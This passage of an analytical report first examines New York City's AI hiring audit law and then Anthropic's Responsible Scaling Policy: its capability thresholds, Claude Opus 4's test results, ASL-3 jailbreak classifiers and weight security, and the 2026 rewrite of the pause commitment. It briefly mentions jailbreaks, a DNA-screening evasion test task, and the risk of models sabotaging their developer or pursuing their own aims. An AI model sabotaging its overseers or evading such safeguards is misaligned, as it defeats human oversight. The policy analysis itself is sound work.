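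Software has spread the simplified version widely. Of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed, all but Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested an 80 percent threshold, some of them for uses unrelated to employment, such as mortgage lending. Watkins and colleagues also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and adopted the 80 percent in IBM's toolkit instead. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that leaving out a limit does not stop people from applying one.

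Even a measure as crude as the impact ratio lets outsiders compare employers if everyone has to use it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. The shared measure also let the researchers check for mistakes, which nobody could do with a company's claim to "avoid unfair bias". The denominator is the rate for the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently.

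Still, Gerchick and colleagues consider the audits inadequate for evaluating bias, mainly because of missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group and calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that group could have had. If a tool selected 27 of 100 women and 30 percent of men, the women's ratio would be 0.9. But if another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 27 in 150, or 18 percent, and their ratio to 0.6.

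On that assumption, 70 percent of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The data behind an audit may also have little to do with the employer that posts it. Employers using the same tool may pool their records, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other firms' records. If there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. The ratio can therefore reasonably prompt a closer look, but it is a poor basis for a conclusion, and employers that publish no audit provide no ratio to examine.

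### Looking for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers had published audits. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and recruited 155 Cornell students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, then obtained two more audits by emailing the employers.

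They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that their tool was not covered, still been looking for an auditor, or posted a report where the students could not find it. The researchers did not know how many employers the law covered, so they could not calculate a violation rate. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never subject to it. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, so the proportions may differ for other jobs.

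Employers often relied on their own reading of the law to decide whether it applied to them. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said it did not. One company that used these hiring tools elsewhere had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Another employer in the sample had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (Gerchick and colleagues' 53 percent is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios.) Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues' figures are what one would expect if employers with poor results withheld their audits, but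 they don't prove that this happened.

### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, was better placed than the students to find out who had stayed silent and why. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints to learn of violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of them never reached the agency.

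The choice of companies matters as much as the difference between 1 and 17. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and gains from stricter enforcement. Reviewing those companies could reveal poor audits, but not employers that had wrongly decided they didn't need an audit.

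The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the agency relied on complaints, which would be rare even if non-compliance were widespread. Applicants seldom know how much weight an employer gave to a tool, and most of those who phoned the hotline to complain might not have got through.

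Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, published by the law firm WilmerHale in November 2026, predicted more aggressive action from the agency, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The prediction covers the agency's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring tools.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The city's final rule covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research finding that industry lobbying shaped this definition. An employer that weights a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equally appears to fall outside the rule, as long as it never uses the score to overrule the recruiter. Two companies can therefore use the same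 software on similar applicants while only one needs an audit.

The employer makes this judgement before any auditor arrives. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But they audit only tools that an employer has already accepted are covered.

Employers have good reason to decide that the audit requirement does not apply to them. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily violations could cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination suit supported by a low published ratio could cost far more. Adding a pass mark of 0.8 would make the audits more meaningful, but it would also give employers with poor tools a stronger reason to avoid them. A precise measure does little to restrain a company that can decide whether the measure applies to it, and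 neither does a capability threshold if the company chooses which models to test.

Regulators often let companies decide whether a rule applies to them, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge, and this can work when someone can check the decision. Taxpayers decide what income to declare, but the tax authority can ask to see their accounts. New York City could require employers that consider their hiring software exempt to say so and explain why. This would give the agency a claim to examine, which it now lacks.

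Illinois's law applies more broadly. Since January 2026, the state has banned uses of AI in employment decisions that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Draft state rules would require employers to give notice whenever AI influences or facilitates such a decision, so an employer could not avoid that duty by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

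## How Anthropic decided whether its models had crossed a threshold

Employers in New York decide for themselves whether the bias-audit law covers their hiring software. Anthropic has more control under its own safety framework, because it wrote the thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and judges the results. But it publishes much of its reasoning, so outsiders can see how it got from a threshold's wording to a decision.

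### From the wording to the pass marks

CBRN-3 is Anthropic's threshold for significant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the help must enable people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" these weapons. The wording in the appendix is "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Read literally, the appendix sets a lower threshold, because help with one stage would be enough. The difference is probably accidental, but it lets whoever interprets the policy choose between two readings.

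The appendix also defines the comparison as how much more an attacker with money, up to a year and no special expertise could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Fixing the baseline at 2023 is sensible because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a large increase. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It has a more exact list of worrying capabilities but treats it as sensitive. Publishing the list could help an attacker, but without it outsiders have only the general wording.

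Anthropic's policy does not set pass marks for its tests. The first version relied on tests specified in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are plausible, but the change lets staff alter a test or its pass mark without amending the policy.

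One internal team tests the model and writes a report, and another criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the officer decides what it means.

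Anthropic's discretion is limited because it bears the burden of proof. Unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model has passed it. In the hypothetical test of 20 tasks, this rule required safeguards for any score above 5.

### Claude Opus 4's results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives these results for the weapons threshold, almost all from biology.

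| Test | Pass mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50 percent; reached above 80 percent | 83 and 72 percent |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1 percent | Above the mark |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
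| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Whole task completed for at least one agent | Parts completed, never the whole |
| Laboratory knowledge, four sets of questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Questioning by biosecurity specialists | None; a written judgement | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors |

The results were mixed. On one virology task, the model scored above the mark that indicated it had reached the threshold. On the knowledge questions, it scored far below the mark and slightly worse than its predecessor, but Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable. The policy has no formula for combining the test results, so the decision-makers had to weigh them.

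In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, just under the lower mark. But with those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50 divided by 38) to 6.3 (76 divided by 12), so groups this small could not show whether the model was above or below either mark. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

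A separate flaw was that no model could have reached the upper mark of 5. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. This didn't affect the decision on Opus 4, because the lower mark already left the question open. But a reader who saw only the two marks and the result would have thought the model was about halfway to a dangerous level.

Anthropic used its discretion differently for Sonnet 4. It scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, which put it in the middle band, where the company's scheme calls for further evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model was still below the mark for having reached the threshold. However, the policy's test is whether the company can rule the threshold out, and the mark for that was 50 percent. Other evidence favoured Sonnet 4, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and Deloitte's view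 that it resembled the previous model. Anthropic may well have been right to release it without the stricter safeguards, but the pass marks alone did not justify doing so.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its earlier models had all operated under ASL-2, and Opus 4 was the first it released under ASL-3. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although it had not found that the model had done so.

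Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new classifiers, separate AI models that check what users type and what Claude writes. They block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons, and are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. Slower monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the classifiers miss. Outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and customers with legitimate needs can apply for exemptions, subject to vetting.

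Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

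The classifiers use what Anthropic called a moderate amount of additional computing power, and they sometimes block legitimate work. The security standard also requires staff, with roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees expected to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent in "security and security-adjacent roles", and the company decides which roles count as adjacent.

Anthropic says that in its tests, the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer that Opus 4 had given to a set of biology prompts. Outside testers still found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it found remedies for them.

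The threshold may not have forced Anthropic to do any of this. Its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes the step as voluntary caution, which the policy "allows". After its previous release, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not the tests required it. But the policy requires the safeguards once Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, so by the time of the launch the company had to apply them, amend the policy or delay the release.

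Anthropic's preparations are the best evidence that the framework had an effect. In October 2024, the company published a plan for ASL-3 with vetted access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to jailbreaks. All four were in place for the launch in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that the costs had been reasonable. Anthropic has reasons to praise its own policy and might have built classifiers anyway, but the 2024 plan makes its claim more credible.

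### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to need. The standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excludes all sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access.

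The size of the exclusion depends on how many people can request access, and the policy gives no number. If any engineer with a plausible reason can apply, the exclusion may cover much of the technical staff.

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. It expects the danger at CBRN-3 to come from many people using an unguarded model, and thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to lead to that kind of widespread use. It also thinks few employees could steal a model, so employees add little to the risk. At the corresponding AI research threshold, Anthropic thinks the dangers generally come from a model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

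Critics found the explanation unconvincing. Criminals commonly break into companies by taking over employees' accounts, so a company not protected against its most trusted employees may not be well protected against outsiders either. The weights will also become more tempting to steal as models become more valuable, and a stolen copy could spread widely. ASL-3 has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including some much more capable than Opus 4. The explanation also fits poorly with Anthropic's own account of ASL-3, published with the launch, which describes a threat model based on the "persistent and unfettered access" that stolen weights would give attackers.

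The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had changed the standard because it did not meet the old one. But the company may have complied throughout, since the policy let it use temporary measures of equal strength until the full standard was in place.

Anthropic's stated reason concerns the risk, which counts in its favour. But the company had been testing versions of Opus 4 during training and had long planned to release its next top model under ASL-3, so it knew it was about to face that standard when it relaxed it. Anthropic could have answered most of the objections by publishing a notice months earlier, with an estimate of how many employees the exclusion covered.

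Anthropic had already dropped a second commitment. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the company had also promised tests to give warning of those thresholds, and that the current policy didn't include them.

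It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic dropped the promise "quietly". The policy's changelog records that Anthropic decided in March 2025 not to keep it, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. But the entry for that month on Anthropic's public page of updates mentions only the new commitment that replaced the promise, so a reader who relied on that page would not have learned about the decision.

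### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic never announced that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold. By February 2026 it had concluded that such findings were much harder to make than expected. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them is not convincing evidence that the risk is high.

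A test becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every dangerous model would pass a biology exam and that an evaluator initially puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 30 percent. If only one in ten harmless models would pass, a pass raises that chance to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or 81 percent. A few years later, nine in ten harmless models would pass because all models know more biology, and a pass would raise the chance only from 30 to 32 percent. A fail would still show that a model is harmless, but almost no new model would fail.

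By May 2025, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had all beaten the experts' average score, which was the mark to beat, on the virology questions with images. Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning that models do too well on it for it to distinguish between them. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still remained under ASL-2 because of other evidence.

Harder tests can replace saturated ones, but they are slow. A randomised laboratory trial published in 2026 compared novices who had access to mid-2025 AI models with novices who had none, 153 people in all. On the main outcome, 5.2 percent of those with the models succeeded, against 6.6 percent of those without, which would be 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better. The results therefore give no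 sign that the models helped, but they don't rule out a rough doubling of the success rate.

In Anthropic's planning trial, by contrast, people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as the control group. The two results are compatible, because someone can write a better plan and still fail to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic called written trials a much weaker stand-in for the real world, where practical skill, materials and persistence also matter. The laboratory result is some evidence that written tests overstate the danger, at least for models of that generation. It applies less well to the newer models that companies were selling by the time it appeared. Anthropic makes the same complaint about an extensive laboratory trial that it supported, which also gave ambiguous results.

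Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so ambiguity led to more safeguards. That worked while the safeguards were practical, but Anthropic expects that one company may be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place alone. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, including the old commitment to pause that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes. One reason it gave was this ambiguity, because it argued that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

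### Judging whether a model can replace a researcher

The threshold for AI research was even harder to test. A model that could do much of the work of developing AI might speed up progress so much that nobody could assess the risks in time. Version 2.2 set the first research threshold, AI R&D-4, at the ability to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 security and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

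Anthropic allowed itself to rule out the capability if a model failed an easier checkpoint, which was doing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On one set of 42 programming problems, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6, below the mark of half. On a task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file, 15 of its 46 attempts (33 percent) succeeded, above the mark of 20 percent. Anthropic declared that test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the capability.

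The company also ran harder tests in which the model had to improve machine-learning code, and the results were again mixed. Opus 4 made one piece of code about 73 times faster, which exceeded the target speedups for the easier versions of the task but not for the hardest. It sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 3 on average, compared with a factor of 4 for an expert.

Alongside these tests, Anthropic surveyed its own researchers. They reported some productivity gains, but all agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher on its own. Anthropic called this judgement a "holistic assessment". It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, based on this assessment and on results well below the marks on most of the tests.

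Anthropic then came to rely more on judgement. In February 2026 it determined that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already noted this problem in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Because of the problem, it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

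The sabotage report covers some of the same ground as the written case that AI R&D-4 requires, so Anthropic did part of what the threshold demands without finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. This resembles the precautionary activation of 2025, except that Anthropic said then that it could not rule out that its model had crossed the relevant threshold. For Opus 4.6, it said it could rule this out, but admitted that its grounds were partly subjective.

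Staff surveys deserve some weight. The threshold is defined by a job at Anthropic, and people who do or supervise that job can notice failures that no benchmark measures, such as a model losing track of why an experiment matters. But they work for the company whose launch depends on their answers, and they may know what it would have to do if they said yes. Outsiders also can't repeat the survey the way they can repeat a coding test. The surveys would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published the questions and the full spread of answers, and put the same questions to outside researchers who have used the model.

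The wording makes it easy to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work would not "fully automate" it, although it might speed up research a great deal. The threshold can also become harder to reach while its text stays the same, because junior researchers who hand their routine coding to a model spend more time on what the model cannot do.

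### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's second research threshold, AI R&D-5, avoids this problem by referring to the speed of progress as a whole. Under version 2.2, a model would reach it if AI development made, or seemed about to make, two years of ordinary progress in one. The company measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computation had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training had added a factor of 3:

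4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

Two such years in one would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000 times. This threshold is more exact than most capability thresholds, but Anthropic described the last factor in the calculation as an informal estimate. If that factor were 2 instead of 3, ordinary growth would be about 24 times a year and the threshold would fall to about 550.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, described the idea as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve, and said that the change did not significantly alter the substance.

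The choice between the two readings could still decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Progress also depends on chips, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double progress. If, for illustration, progress grew with the square root of research effort, doubling productivity would speed it up by only about 41 percent. A model with that effect would cross the threshold if it measured productivity but fall well short if it measured progress. Anthropic may always have meant the more permissive reading, and it published the clarification with a marked-up comparison of the texts. But the amendment ruled out a reading under which the company would have had to act sooner.

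In May 2026, version 3.3 revised another threshold, for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's public summary says the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern". A month earlier, version 3.2 had let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Under the 2025 policy, outside experts could advise on an assessment, but Anthropic chose them.

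## How Anthropic's commitment to pause was rewritten, 2023 to 2026

A capability threshold restrains a company only through what the company must do when it reaches the threshold. For almost two and a half years, Anthropic promised in its policy to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026. Nine months later, it held back new models, apparently by choice.

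### The promise to stop

Version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

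Version 2.0, of October 2024, still included the promise but made it easier to meet. Anthropic could use temporary measures of equal strength while it finished the full ones. It also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help automatically required stricter safeguards, but now this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, was not dangerous enough to need the stricter safeguards.

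The promise itself remained in the next two updates. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

| Version | Effective | Main change to what Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level |
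| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same promise, with temporary measures and less detailed safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in certain competitive situations; publish roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | "Strongly consider" pausing in other situations |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review |
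| 3.3 | May 2026 | New weapons threshold; changed rules for updates between reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New research threshold; fewer employees see the full Risk Report |

### What happened to the numbers

The early versions also had numerical rules about when and how to test. Anthropic had to run a full assessment whenever effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, had grown fourfold. If a new model used twice the computation of the last one assessed, and its training methods were twice as efficient, its effective compute was 2 × 2 = 4 times as large and Anthropic had to test again. To account for improvements made after training, it also had to retest after three months under version 1.0 and after six months under version 2.0.

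When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy, it reported four lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced version 1.0's autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an amendment. It had left basic techniques for improving a model's performance out of some tests. It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for between a tested model and the threshold, to leave room for further scaling.

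Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had put safety at much risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But in three of the four cases it also changed the rule, doubling the interval, resolving the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and dropping the buffer. It had reasons for each change. For example, the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected in 2024 that the revised thresholds were less precise than the old ones. Anthropic's changelog supports the objection. General requirements replaced fixed tests, the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic replied in effect that nobody yet knows how large a buffer should be, which is a fair criticism of the number six. But even an arbitrary number let Anthropic's staff see that they had missed it, which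 a requirement to give "informal estimates" would not have done.

Version 3.0 replaced the fourfold trigger with a calendar, under which Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. At Anthropic's estimated growth rates for computation and algorithms from 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year and took nearly seven months to quadruple. The calendar would therefore have required reports at least as often as the old trigger required tests. But the calendar does not speed up when progress does, as the trigger did. If two years of growth were compressed into one, effective compute would quadruple in less than three and a half months and grow about twelvefold in six months, the longest gap the calendar allows between reports.

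Anthropic partly covers this gap. If it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publicly explain how the model changes the report's analysis. It has 30 days to do the same for certain powerful models it uses only internally. Both duties depend on the company's own judgement of the model, whereas the old trigger depended on a quantity it could calculate.

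### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't. An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors.

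| Situation | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until it matches their reduction of risk |
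| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If instead several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, Anthropic does not have to delay, although this is probably the situation that worries people most.

Under the 2025 policy, doubt about a model led to more safeguards, but version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, whose unreleased models it usually cannot inspect. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

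The delay also covers fewer dangers than the old pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research. A model that greatly helped a well-funded group build a new biological weapon, but did little for AI research, would not trigger a delay under the appendix even if Anthropic were far ahead.

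### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite besides the ambiguity of its tests. It thought governments had moved slowly and that US federal politics had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. It also doubted that one company could build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Its example was SL5, a security level that the research organisation RAND defined for stopping the most capable attackers from stealing a model. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from the national security community.

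Ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade others, but Anthropic could still apply safeguards to its own models, as it did for Claude Opus 4. The difficulty of the safeguards is a better reason for the rewrite, since nobody can put impossible safeguards in place, but the old policy provided for that situation by requiring Anthropic to pause.

Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so leniently that it would easily comply. It considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. That decision counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would have found this much harder to notice than a change to the promise itself.

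Anthropic uses a collective-action argument to explain why it would not simply stop. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Its pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

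The argument depends on how much worse the others become when a careful company pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its competitors add 8. If the careful company pauses, its 2 points disappear, but its competitors lose the benefit of its research and example. The pause helps if the competitors' contribution rises to 9, because the total falls from 10 to 9, but it does harm if their contribution rises to 11. The policy contains no estimate of this effect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is large.

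Every other developer can use the same argument, including the one with the weakest protections. If they all accept it, nobody stops, even if each would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors partly addresses this by giving them some assurance that Anthropic will not exploit their caution, but it does not address a competitor that refuses to be careful.

Anthropic also made the argument harder to use. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and of the benefits of continuing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

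Karnofsky's 2024 case for if-then commitments offers some support for the change because it allowed for an escape clause. One could see version 3.0 as such a clause, written down before anyone had to use it. But his clause would keep the promise in force until a competitor came close. Version 3.0 reverses that default by requiring Anthropic to delay on its own only once it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

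### Withdrawing a promise and breaking it

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of writing a policy that "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". That is nearly right but slightly too strong, because the policy still requires Anthropic to delay alone if it has a clear lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with examples of good conduct, including supporting California's Senate Bill 53, filtering biological content aggressively and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave something up by making these choices, but still calls it "a frustrating company" that can be deeply disappointing.

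Calvin and Amodei are partly talking about different things. Amodei's examples are reasons to trust the people who run Anthropic now. A commitment is supposed to help even those who do not trust them, or who expect the management or the commercial pressure to change. Someone could accept every example and still object that outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when Anthropic would have to stop.

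Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has reported that Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. His account is secondhand, but the text up to 2025 made that description reasonable. While version 2.2 was in force, staff would have violated it by training or releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The policy was less binding on the people who could amend it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Employees who called the policy binding were right that they had to follow it, but wrong if they meant that Anthropic could not drop it.

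Openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. Anthropic announced the rewrite, gave its reasons and kept the earlier versions online, whereas Google had deleted its weapons exclusion without mentioning it. Because Anthropic's change was public, employees could resign in protest, and legislators who had counted on voluntary pauses could reconsider. Anthropic also acted before it reached the levels at which it expected the promise to become very hard to keep, so it did not have to choose between breaking the promise and amending it in a hurry.

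But an open withdrawal can still harm people who relied on the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who joined because of the commitment to pause may have turned down other jobs. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and the policy does not require earlier notice. If Anthropic had to publish a draft several months before weakening a commitment, employees and outsiders would at least have time to object.

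Because Anthropic withdrew the promise early, nobody will learn whether it would have kept it once that required a major sacrifice. The lapses of the first year are weak evidence either way. They were minor and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but in the same announcement it relaxed some of the rules it had failed to follow.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

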